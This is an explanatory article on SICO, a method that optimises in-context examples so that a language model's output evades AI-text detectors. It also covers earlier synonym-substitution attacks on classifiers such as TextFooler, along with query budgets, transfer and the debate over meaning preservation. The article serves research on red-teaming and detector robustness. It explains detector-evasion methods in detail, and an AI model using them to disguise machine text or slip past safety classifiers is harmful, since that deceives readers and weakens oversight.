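# Substitution-based in-context example optimisation (SICO) and automated attacks on text classifiers

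## Classifiers, scores and automated search

Substitution-based in-context example optimisation (SICO) builds prompts that lead a language model to write text which AI-text detectors fail to recognise as machine-made. *Large Language Models can be Guided to Evade AI-Generated Text Detection* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to test how easily such detectors fail. SICO swaps words and sentences inside the examples in a prompt and keeps the swaps that lower a detector's score. It belongs to a family of automated attacks on text classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Researchers were already fooling simple spam filters in 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

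### From text to score to decision

A text classifier takes in a text and returns a numerical score. In a spam filter, the score represents how spam-like a message is. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also flags more legitimate messages.

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. A safety classifier, also called a guardrail model, instead judges a text's content and flags harmful requests or outputs. A chatbot operator might run one on users' messages and another on the chatbot's replies. Both detectors and safety classifiers return a score and need a threshold to turn it into a label.

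Detectors of AI-generated text include trained, statistical and watermark-based types. To build a trained detector, developers collect human and AI texts and fit a neural network to tell them apart. SICO's search was guided by a trained detector, a version of the small language model RoBERTa fine-tuned on text from GPT-3.5.

Statistical detectors do without that training and use an existing language model to measure how predictable each token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the tokens before it. Log-Rank averages the tokens' positions in the model's ranked lists of guesses, which tend to be nearer the top for machine text. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and measures how far its probability drops.

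Watermark detectors look for a pattern that the model's owner adds to text during generation. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) compares seven detectors but leaves out watermarking because most of the text that people want to check has no watermark.

Scores from different detectors do not share a scale, so a threshold that suits one can be useless for another. *Who Writes What* (2025) repeats an example from RAID, a large benchmark for detectors. With the threshold at a natural-looking 0.5, the statistical detector GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts, the trained detector RADAR flagged 3.48%, and Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two related language models, flagged none.

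The usual remedy is to set the threshold using human texts. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, scored half of their human documents with each detector, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores, and measured everything on the other half. About 1% of human documents should then score above the threshold. In the held-out half, 1.1% did so in one collection of texts and 0.9% in the other.

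### Two measures of a classifier

Call the texts that a classifier ought to flag positives (for a detector, the AI texts) and the others negatives. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive above a random negative. To compute it, pair every AI text with every human text and count the pairs in which the AI text has the higher score:

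AUC = (pairs in the right order + half of the tied pairs) / (all pairs)

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUC does not use a single threshold, but the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate does. Evaluators set the threshold so that a stated share of the negatives, often 1%, score above it. The detection rate is the share of positives that also score above it.

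Two detectors can tie on the first measure and differ widely on the second. Suppose three people and a language model write short notes on how to water a fern, three human notes and three AI notes in all, and two detectors give them these invented scores:

| | Human notes | AI notes | AUC | AI notes caught, no false alarms | AI notes caught, one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.95 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 6/9 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
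| Detector B | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.90 | 6/9 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Detector A scores every AI note above the same two human notes and below the third, so the AI note scores higher in six of the nine pairs. Detector B scores two AI notes above all three human notes and the other AI note below them all, which also gives six pairs. Both detectors therefore have an AUC of 0.67.

If the operator allows no false alarms, Detector A's threshold has to be above 0.95 to avoid flagging the fern owner's note, and it then catches no AI notes. Detector B's threshold can be set at 0.60, where it catches two. If the operator tolerates one false alarm in three, A catches all three AI notes and B still catches two.

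A detector with a high AUC can still miss most AI texts at a low false-positive rate. On unaltered text, Shill and Nandi measured an AUC of 0.874 for RADAR and 0.854 for Binoculars, but at 1% false positives RADAR caught 24% of the AI texts and Binoculars caught 74%. Tufts and colleagues found a detector with an AUC of 0.89 on one task that caught fewer than a fifth of the AI texts at the same false-positive rate.

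The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered. In *Beyond Easy Wins*, Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025) object that this area gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, including rates at which no school could responsibly run a detector. Their version gives more weight to low rates, so that a false-positive rate of 5% counts half as much as one of zero. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten texts, more simply uses the detection rate at 1% false positives as its main measure and AUC as a secondary one.

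An attack can raise a detector's AUC while lowering its detection rate at a low false positive rate, so someone who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the attack had helped the detector. When Shill and Nandi compared paraphrased AI texts with untouched human ones, the AUC of Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 74% to 68%.

AUC does still have the practical advantage of needing fewer texts. Lu and colleagues used 200 human texts for each task. With that many, a threshold at 1% false positives depends on the two or three texts that happen to score highest, whereas AUC uses all 200.

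Lu and colleagues report SICO's main results as AUC, and many of the values are below 0.5. For example, the Log-Rank detector's AUC on encyclopaedia-style passages fell from 0.914 to 0.147 after GPT-3.5 rewrote the AI texts using a SICO prompt. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to random guessing, though Lu and colleagues loosely describe lower values that way too. At 0.147, the AI text scores higher in only about 15% of pairs of one AI text and one human text, so the detector usually ranks the human text as more likely to be AI-written.

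Reversing the detector's scores would raise its AUC on rewritten AI text to 0.853, but its AUC on ordinary AI text would then be 0.086. The operator does not know in advance which texts someone has rewritten, so reversing the scores would not fix the detector.

### The parts of an automated search

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The practice began in the military and spread to cybersecurity and then to AI, where testers range from hired specialists to unpaid volunteers. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) explain that developers want to automate red-teaming because automation allows broader testing for less money and time, exposes fewer people to distressing material, and lets developers run the same procedure on many systems. They also caution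 that the field has no standard definition of success and that ready-made attacks tend to miss harms that depend on local context, so they recommend using automation to assist human testers rather than replace them.

SICO and related methods all specify something to change, a set of allowed changes, a score to improve and a search rule that picks what to try next. This scheme is close to that of *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which rebuilt 16 published attacks from four kinds of interchangeable components: a transformation, constraints, a goal function and a search method. The transformation proposes changes and the constraints reject any that break the grammar or shift the meaning, so together they define the allowed changes. The goal function determines from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded. *TextAttack* doesn't list the thing to change because it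 is always the input text.

For example, suppose a detector scores the sentence "The garden looks lovely in spring" at 0.80. The substitution candidates are "pretty" and "beautiful" for "lovely", and "seems" and "appears" for "looks". The meaning constraint is that the new sentence must still express the same compliment about the garden. The aim is to lower the detector's score.

A greedy search deals with one position at a time and keeps the lowest-scoring option. "Pretty" gives a score of 0.65 and "beautiful" 0.85, so the search keeps "pretty". With "pretty" in place, "seems" gives 0.70 and "appears" 0.60, so the search ends on "The garden appears pretty in spring".

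Those steps required five scores, including the first, while trying every combination would have required nine. In a text with ten such positions and four candidates for each, the greedy rule needs 41 scores and an exhaustive search needs nearly ten million. However, the greedy rule is not guaranteed to find the best combination, because the effect of one swap can depend on another.

*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) separates the search space, meaning all the texts that the allowed changes can reach, from the algorithm that explores it. One attack may beat another because its algorithm is better, or just because its looser constraints allow substitutions that a careful reader would reject. To find out which, researchers have to compare the attacks within the same search space.

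An automated attack can change something other than the text that the classifier scores. SICO changes the examples in a prompt, which influence the output through in-context learning, where a language model can learn a task from a few worked examples without any change to its parameters.

A prompt might pair the note "Monday, 9 am: dentist" with the sentence "See the dentist on Monday at nine", and "Friday, 6 pm: choir" with "Go to choir on Friday at six". If the prompt then ends with "Sunday, noon: lunch", the model will most likely continue with "Have lunch on Sunday at noon", although no instruction states the rule. If the two example sentences are written in a stiff, formal style, the third probably will be too. Earlier research on such examples, according to Lu and colleagues, dealt with selecting, ordering and formatting them, whereas SICO edits their wording.

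### Access, queries and transfer

A search is limited by the tester's access to the target model. With white-box access, the tester knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which changes would move the score most. With black-box access, the tester can only submit texts and read the results, as any customer of an online service could.

NIST further divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, in which the attacker receives the classifier's confidence score, and decision-based attacks, in which the attacker receives only the final label. If the classifier had returned only labels, with a threshold of 0.5, it would have labelled every version of the garden sentence "AI", and the greedy rule would have had no basis for choosing among them.

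Queries take time and often cost money, so a query budget caps the number of times a search may consult the target or its stand-in. NIST calls keeping that number low the main challenge of black-box attacks, and reports that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The budget is often chosen for convenience. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), for example, gave its word-substitution search 200 queries during training, when speed mattered, and 2,000 for evaluation. A report that an attack failed therefore means little without the budget, because a classifier that withstands 200 queries may fail at 1,500.

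A tester who cannot query the target, or cannot afford to, can guide the search with scores from a proxy detector. Transfer is success against a target that the search never queried. Lu and colleagues built their main SICO prompts against a single proxy, the RoBERTa-based detector, and tested the resulting texts on that detector and five others, with one attempt per text. Only the results on the other five, including Log-Rank's fall to 0.147, count as transfer.

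Several studies that NIST reviews explain that attacks transfer because separately trained models tend to draw intersecting boundaries between the classes, so a text that crosses one boundary has a fair chance of crossing another. But the overlap is only partial. In Shill and Nandi's tests, swapping about a fifth of a text's words for synonyms lowered the AUC of each of the seven statistical detectors by between 0.17 and 0.29. The two trained detectors lost only 0.01 and 0.03, so someone who tested the swaps on RADAR alone would have thought them nearly harmless.

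## TextFooler and the origins of synonym substitution

SICO takes its word swaps from earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. An image can be altered invisibly by making tiny changes to thousands of pixels. Readers can see any change to a text, so researchers tried changes that should make no difference to them, such as swapping a word for its synonym.

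### A genetic search

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked two classifiers using only their outputs and confidence scores. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (textual entailment).

Their program found synonyms with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" also have similar uses, so the program used a "counter-fitted" embedding, adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. For a randomly chosen word, it took up to eight near neighbours, used a language model to keep the four that best suited the surrounding words, and inserted the one that most raised the classifier's score for the wrong label.

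The program created 60 variants, each by making one such swap in a fresh copy of the text. If none fooled the classifier, it kept the best variant unchanged and replaced the rest to form the next generation. For each replacement, it picked two parents, favouring those with higher scores for the wrong label, took each word at random from one parent or the other, and then made one more swap. The search failed if no variant had fooled the classifier after 20 generations, or if it had to change more than 20% of a review's words (25% for entailment).

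The genetic search succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of their words on average. A greedy version that made the same kind of swaps one at a time succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. On entailment, the genetic search succeeded on 70% of examples, because the sentences it could edit averaged only nine words and had few places to make a change.

Researchers have since used genetic search to attack AI-text detectors, and still use it against other classifiers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) evolves a population of altered texts with the same two aims, to get a wrong label and to stay close to the original.

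### TextFooler step by step

A population of 60 variants uses a lot of queries. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, makes a single greedy pass through the text instead, starting with the words that matter most to the classifier. To find them, it deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls:

importance of a word = score of the full text − score of the text without that word

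If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance score. It then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, since replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

For example, a sentiment classifier with a threshold of 0.5 might give the review "A charming film with a clever script" a positive score of 0.90. (All scores here are invented.) Without "charming" the score falls to 0.62, without "clever" to 0.75, without "script" to 0.86 and without "film" to 0.88. The importance scores are therefore 0.28, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02, and TextFooler starts with "charming".

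It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding and discards any whose cosine similarity to the word is too low. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.) Jin and colleagues give the minimum as 0.7, but TextAttack's developers found that the released code effectively uses 0.5, which admits looser matches. Suppose the candidates are "delightful", "pleasant", "quaint", "seductive" and "charm".

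TextFooler checks that each candidate is the same part of speech as the original word, which rules out the noun "charm". It also checks that the new sentence is close in meaning to the old one, using a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one list of numbers. In this example, "seductive" fails the second check. The classifier then scores the review with each remaining word, giving 0.88 for "delightful", 0.70 for "pleasant" and 0.64 for "quaint". None of them changes the classification to negative, so TextFooler keeps "quaint", which has the lowest score, and moves on to "clever".

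Here "smart" gives 0.56, "cunning" 0.46 and "crafty" 0.41. Once any candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the successful candidate whose sentence is most similar to the original, even if another has a lower score. If that is "cunning", the search ends with "A quaint film with a cunning script" after 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the candidates. Most people would still call the review favourable, although "quaint" is fainter praise than "charming".

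### What TextFooler achieved in 2019

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on five classification tasks and two entailment datasets, with 1,000 texts from each. Their targets for classification were a convolutional network, an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text word by word) and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For entailment they attacked BERT and two older models, InferSent and ESIM. BERT held up best on the classification tasks, and even so its accuracy collapsed:

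| Task | BERT's accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake-news detection | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
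| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

The convolutional network fell from 89.2% to zero on full-length film reviews, with 3.5% of the words changed.

The BERT model in the table had 110 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading language models, and these dated results cannot be used to predict how a current classifier would perform. They are still relevant to SICO because the detector that guided its search was based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

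Much of the attack's effect came from the importance ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on single-sentence film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the full method. The sentence-similarity check weakened the attack only slightly, since accuracy on the same task would have been 6.2% without it.

Adversarial examples transferred poorly between models on sentiment. The LSTM still correctly labelled 85% of the reviews that had fooled BERT. Entailment examples transferred better, with the two older models correctly labelling only 55% and 58% of those that had fooled BERT.

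Jin and colleagues also had people judge 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered entailment examples. The judges gave the altered film-review sentences 4.01 out of 5 for grammar, against 4.22 for the originals. They assigned the same label to the original and altered versions 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for entailment. The altered sentences averaged 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for entailment on a scale where 1 meant "similar", 0.5 "ambiguous" and 0 "dissimilar". Jin and colleagues acknowledged some errors, such as replacing "is biking" with "is motorcycle".

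### From synonym lists to masked language models

The simplest source of candidate replacements is a thesaurus. PWWS, another attack from 2019, used WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. But PWWS ignored the senses. Chiang and Lee (2022) point out in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" when a travel agent recommends staying at home, but not when a reviewer recommends a film. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news articles, 20% received a synonym for the right sense and 75% received one for the wrong sense.

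Embeddings give more candidates than a thesaurus, but a word still has the same list in every sentence. From 2020, attacks such as BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE instead got their candidates from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. The attacker can hide the word and take the model's top predictions for the gap, or leave the word visible and take its other top predictions for that position. In both cases the candidates depend on the whole sentence, so they should read more smoothly.

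A word can fit a gap in a sentence but mean something different from the original word. In "A ___ film with a clever script", "short", "French" and "dull" all fit as well as "charming". Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced and generated 30 candidates for each by three methods. The lists from the counter-fitted embedding contained an average of about 1.2 WordNet synonyms, of which 0.2 had the right sense. BERT's lists contained an average of 0.4 synonyms when the original word was hidden and 0.7 when it was visible, and they occasionally included antonyms.

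Those counts are somewhat harsh, since WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the words it leaves out. But human ratings put the methods in a similar order. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed crowdworkers 100 swaps from each of four attacks, in context, and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 7, TextFooler averaged 3.47, PWWS 2.70, BERT-Attack 2.55 and BAE 1.85. BAE scored lowest even though it had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four, so passing that check does not guarantee that a swap preserves the meaning.

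### The dispute over meaning

Most of these attacks rest on the claim that the altered text keeps the original's meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested this for TextFooler and the genetic search by asking people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic search 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors than in the originals in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic search's. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

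Morris and colleagues attribute the much better earlier ratings to the question raters were asked. Jin and colleagues had asked whether two sentences were similar, and people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. The ratings collected by Alzantot and colleagues were not very reassuring anyway. Their 20 volunteers gave the original sentiment in 92.3% of responses, but rated the pairs 2.23 on average on a scale from 1 ("very similar") to 4 ("very different"), close to the middle.

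Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints until people on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that the altered text preserved the original meaning. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and rejected any swap that the grammar checker flagged as introducing an error. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word-similarity threshold made the most difference. Removing it raised the success rate on single-sentence film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

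Looser limits on which words counted as synonyms also explain why TextFooler had reported higher success rates than its predecessor, the genetic search. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of film-review sentences and TextFooler on 91.1%. Under the strict constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's real advantage was that it needed far fewer queries, with 77 per text under its own constraints against more than 3,200 for the genetic search.

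Hauser and colleagues found another weakness in how TextFooler applies its similarity check. The check compares each new version of the text with the previous version rather than the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. Comparing each version with the original, at the same threshold, cut the attack's success rate against BERT from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

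Hauser and colleagues also estimated how many successful attacks preserve meaning. People had at least somewhat agreed that 24% of TextFooler's individual swaps did so. If an attack preserves meaning only when every swap does, and swaps are independent, then an attack with two swaps preserves meaning with probability 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%, and one with three swaps with probability 1.4%. Averaging over the number of swaps in each attack, they concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

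That figure depends on a strict standard and a shaky assumption. Good swaps may cluster in the same texts, in which case more attacks would be valid than the formula implies. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate, if anything, overstates the number of valid attacks, because the last swap in an attack tends to be weak and because readers notice several changes more readily than one. Even if the true number were five times their estimate, most of TextFooler's successful attacks would still be invalid.

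Stricter thresholds help only if the tools that enforce them are accurate. Chiang and Lee replaced words in news articles with random common words, and the sentence encoder's similarity score mostly stayed above 0.80 even after ten replacements. Many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The encoder also scored antonyms about as highly as synonyms. Raising the word threshold favours another kind of bad swap, in which a word is replaced by a different form of itself, because the embedding puts "recommend" closer to "recommends" than to a true synonym. The grammar checker misses many of the resulting errors. When Chiang and Lee introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors per text, it reported only 0.97. Robustness certificates have the same problem. They prove that no allowed substitution can change a classifier's label, so their value depends on which substitutions are allowed.

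The attack that Morris and colleagues tightened often succeeds by changing a word's ending. In one of their examples, BERT switched from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films". The plural is hardly a synonym, but any reader would still take the sentence as advice not to go, so the classifier's mistake is real.

The largest of these human studies suggests that both sides were partly right. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words, both originals and versions altered by nine attacks. Readers identified the right sentiment for 88.8% of the originals and 85.9% of TextFooler's versions, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a faster version of the 2018 genetic attack, the figure was similar, at 84.2%. Accuracy was much lower for the attacks based on masked language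 models, at 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for both BAE and CLARE, which is barely better than chance.

But when the same people compared TextFooler's versions with the originals, they rated the preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. They also suspected computer involvement in 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. TextFooler usually preserves the label but often fails to preserve the meaning, since a review can stay recognisably positive while its details change. Keeping the label is enough to show that a sentiment classifier has made a mistake, but not that the two texts mean the same thing.

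How much it matters that an altered text sounds odd depends on who reads it. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news, spam and phishing messages have to convince a person after they get past a filter, so clumsy alterations defeat the purpose. Morris and colleagues give the opposite case of someone sharing a pirated document, whose readers know that someone has tampered with the text and don't mind as long as they can still learn what it says.

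## How SICO optimises the examples in a prompt

SICO searches once for each kind of task, whereas TextFooler starts a new search for every text. SICO edits a handful of worked examples in a prompt until a language model that imitates them writes text with low detector scores. The user can then reuse the finished prompt by adding a new question or topic, and the model answers in the style of the examples without further searching or detector queries.

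The user gives up some certainty by using SICO instead of TextFooler, whose search ends with a known outcome for each text. A SICO prompt lowers a detector's scores only on average, so the detector may still catch any particular text.

### The data and the description of human style

SICO needs two sets of data. The first, D, contains K triplets, and Lu and colleagues set K to 8. Each triplet has the form

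(x_ic, y_AI, y_human)

where x_ic is a task input, y_AI is the language model's output for that input, and y_human is a person's output for it. ("ic" stands for "in-context".) If the task were answering questions about houseplants, x_ic might be "How do you water a fern?", y_AI might be "Regular watering is essential for a healthy fern", and y_human might be "Mine gets a mugful on Sundays".

The second set, X_eval, holds 32 other inputs, which SICO uses only to test prompts. Because the sets don't overlap, SICO never tests a prompt on a question from that prompt's own examples.

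SICO first gives the language model the eight pairs of outputs and prompts it to describe what is distinctive about the human ones. The model's reply, called t_feature, is a short description of style in ordinary English. For the fern answers, it might be "People describe their own habits and leave out general advice".

Some of these descriptions do nothing to fool a detector, so SICO collects five, tries each one in a prompt that has no examples yet, and keeps the one that works best on X_eval. In a separate test, three descriptions that came from different sets of texts lowered a detector's AUC by 0.29, 0.26 and 0.14. Because SICO selects by detector score, the chosen description may not be an accurate account of how people write.

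### The first prompt

The obvious next step would be to use the human outputs as the examples. SICO instead asks the language model to paraphrase its own outputs in the style that the description sets out:

y_ic = LLM(t_feature ⊕ p_para ⊕ y_AI)

Here ⊕ means joining pieces of text end to end, p_para is an instruction to paraphrase, and LLM(…) is whatever the language model writes when given the text in brackets. The result, y_ic, is the output half of one in-context example. SICO does this for all eight triplets and assembles the first prompt:

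p = t_feature ⊕ p_task ⊕ (x_ic, y_ic) for each of the K examples

The term p_task is the task instruction, such as "answer the question". The human outputs do not appear in the prompt and affect it only through the description.

### Scoring a prompt

To measure how good a prompt is, SICO uses it. The language model answers all 32 inputs in X_eval, a proxy detector scores the answers, and SICO calculates the prompt's utility:

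U(p) = 1 − (1 / |X_eval|) × Σ P_AI(LLM(p ⊕ x))

The sum Σ runs over every input x in X_eval, and |X_eval| is the number of inputs. LLM(p ⊕ x) is the text the model writes when it receives the prompt followed by x. P_AI is the proxy detector's estimate of the probability that a language model wrote that text. Utility is therefore one minus the average AI probability, and higher is better. For example, if three inputs had scores of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.20, the average would be 0.50 and the utility would be 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

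The formula doesn't use human texts, whereas AUC compares AI texts with human ones. A search that aimed only to make the two indistinguishable would stop once their scores overlapped, but SICO keeps rewarding lower scores even when they are already below those of most human texts. This helps explain why so many of the AUCs that Lu and colleagues report are below 0.5.

The formula also has no term for quality, so a prompt that led the model to write low-scoring nonsense would have very high utility. SICO protects against this only indirectly, by trying to keep the examples sensible and relying on the model to imitate them.

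### Rewriting the examples in rounds

SICO then improves the examples over N rounds, with N set to 6. For each example, the aim is to find

y_ic* = the y′ in SIM(y_ic) that has the lowest P_AI(y′)

where SIM(y_ic) is the set of texts that mean roughly the same as the current output y_ic, y′ is any text in that set, and y_ic* is the best of them. This is the meaning constraint in SICO.

An early version of the paper expressed the similarity constraint as a score that had to exceed a threshold, but the published algorithm does not calculate this score. SICO instead treats any text produced from the original by permitted substitutions as similar, so how similar the two texts actually are depends on the quality of the substitutes.

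The rounds alternate between sentence-level and word-level substitution. In sentence-level rounds, the language model writes paraphrases of each sentence, using the same style description and paraphrasing instruction as before. In word-level rounds, SICO looks up synonyms in WordNet for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It drops any that are a different part of speech from the original word or that a masked language model assigns a low probability in the context.

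A substitute must therefore be a WordNet synonym and also fit the sentence plausibly, whereas PWWS and BERT-Attack each required only one of these. Requiring both should remove many of the worst substitutes, though a synonym for the wrong sense of a word can still pass.

At the end of each round, SICO puts the rewritten examples into a new prompt and calculates the prompt's utility. If the new prompt has higher utility than the best one so far, SICO adopts it and starts the next round from the new examples. Otherwise, it discards the rewrites and starts the next round from the previous examples. After the last round, SICO returns the best prompt.

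Meaning can drift over several successful rounds because SICO looks for substitutes for the current words in each round, rather than for those in the first paraphrase. It may end up with a synonym of a synonym, a weakness it shares with TextFooler.

Calculating utility takes the most language-model compute. SICO does this for five descriptions, the first prompt and six revised prompts, which makes 12 calculations and 384 generated texts. The substitutions need many more detector scores. If each of the eight examples had 50 replaceable words with four candidates each, a single word-level round would take 1,600 scores. But SICO sends these queries to a proxy detector and has to make them only once per task.

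### The greedy step

In each round, SICO chooses a candidate for every position in a text. It tries each candidate with the rest of the text unchanged and records the proxy detector's score. It then picks the lowest-scoring candidate for each position and applies all these choices at once.

The greedy search on the garden sentence earlier kept "pretty" in place while it tested "seems" and "appears", whereas SICO would have tested them with "lovely" still in the sentence. No score in SICO depends on an earlier choice, so a program can send all the candidates to the detector together. However, SICO never scores the combination it ends up with.

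Suppose one example contains the sentence "Begin by filling the small jug", and only two words have candidates: "start" for "begin", and "little" for "small". A detector gives these invented scores:

| Version | AI probability |
|---|---|
| Begin by filling the small jug | 0.90 |
| Start by filling the small jug | 0.60 |
| Begin by filling the little jug | 0.70 |
| Start by filling the little jug | 0.80 |

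Each swap lowers the score on its own, so SICO makes both, and the sentence then scores 0.80. That is lower than the original score but higher than the score with either swap alone. If the effects had added up, the score would have fallen to 0.40.

A search that kept each improvement before testing the next change would have done better here. It would have changed "begin" to "start", for a score of 0.60, and then kept "small", because also changing it to "little" would have raised the score to 0.80.

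SICO's output also depends on whether the original word is among the candidates. If it is, SICO keeps it whenever every synonym would raise the score. If it isn't, SICO has to replace every content word that has an acceptable synonym. For example, if "pitcher" were the only candidate for "jug", SICO would make the swap even if that alone raised the score from 0.90 to 0.93.

Lu and colleagues' appendix on word substitution doesn't make clear whether the original word is one of the candidates. Their pseudocode defines the candidates as synonyms or paraphrases of the original, which suggests that the original is excluded. But a WordNet synonym set includes the word itself, so a program that used the whole set would include it too. This makes no difference in the two-word example, because each swap does better than the original word when tried alone.

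### What the prompt-level check corrects

SICO compares the prompts' utilities at the end of each round, which makes up for some of the greedy step's mistakes. Suppose the two swaps together had given 0.97 instead of 0.80. The greedy step would still have made both, and the new prompt would have contained a more AI-like sentence than before. If the model's answers then scored higher as well, the new prompt's utility would be lower, and SICO would reject it and keep the earlier prompt.

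The check cannot recover a good combination that the greedy step skipped. If the old prompt had a utility of 0.30 and the new one, with the 0.80 sentence, has 0.38, SICO accepts the new prompt because it is an improvement. A prompt with the 0.60 sentence might have reached 0.50, but SICO never builds it.

Later rounds may also miss the best wording. Suppose the sentence-level round in between changes nothing, and SICO returns to "Start by filling the little jug", which now scores 0.80. Changing "start" back to "begin" gives 0.70, and changing "little" back to "small" gives 0.60. Each change lowers the score on its own, so SICO makes both, which restores the original sentence and its score of 0.90. If the check rejects that version, the next word-level round will propose the same two changes again. The search is then stuck at 0.80, even though changing only "little" would lower the score to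 0.60.

The check also accepts or rejects all eight rewritten examples together, so a poor rewrite can survive if the other seven are good enough, and one very damaging rewrite can cause seven good ones to be discarded. The pseudocode in an early version of the paper ran the check after each example, which would have made a bad rewrite easier to isolate but required 48 checks and 1,536 generated texts over six rounds. Lu and colleagues later moved the check to the end of each round, which reduced those numbers to six checks and 192 texts.

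Chance can also affect which prompt SICO adopts. A language model at its default settings can write different answers to the same prompt, and SICO adopts a new prompt after any increase in utility, however small. With 32 inputs, one answer that happens to score 0.02 instead of 0.98 raises the utility by 0.03, which could be enough to decide a close comparison. Calculating utility on more inputs or requiring a minimum improvement would make this less likely, but the first would take more computation and the second would sometimes reject real improvements.

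### Direct generation and paraphrasing

SICO has two versions. In SICO-Gen, the language model does the task directly from the finished prompt. In SICO-Para, the model first does the task in the ordinary way, then uses the SICO prompt to rewrite the result. The search is the same in both, except that in SICO-Para the inputs in D and X_eval are AI-written texts and the task instruction is to paraphrase them.

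For the houseplant questions, the versions would compare as follows:

| | SICO-Gen | SICO-Para |
|---|---|---|
| Input in each example | A question about a plant | An ordinary AI answer to the question |
| Output in each example | An optimised answer | An optimised rewrite of that answer |
| What the user supplies | A new question | An existing answer |
| Model calls per finished text, starting from a question | One | Two |

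An early version of the paper presented direct generation as SICO's main advantage over paraphrasing tools, because it avoids the loss of meaning or quality that rewriting can cause. SICO-Gen also tends to have a shorter prompt, because a question is shorter than a full answer. SICO-Para is more flexible, since it can rewrite text from any source, including a different language model.

The two versions also differ in what happens when the search changes an example's meaning. In SICO-Gen, the changed example may still answer its question well. In SICO-Para, each example pairs a text with its rewrite, so a changed example demonstrates inaccurate paraphrasing, which the model may copy. A reader can check the meaning of SICO-Para's finished text against the original, but can judge SICO-Gen's only by whether it does what the task required.

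### Low-scoring examples and low-scoring outputs

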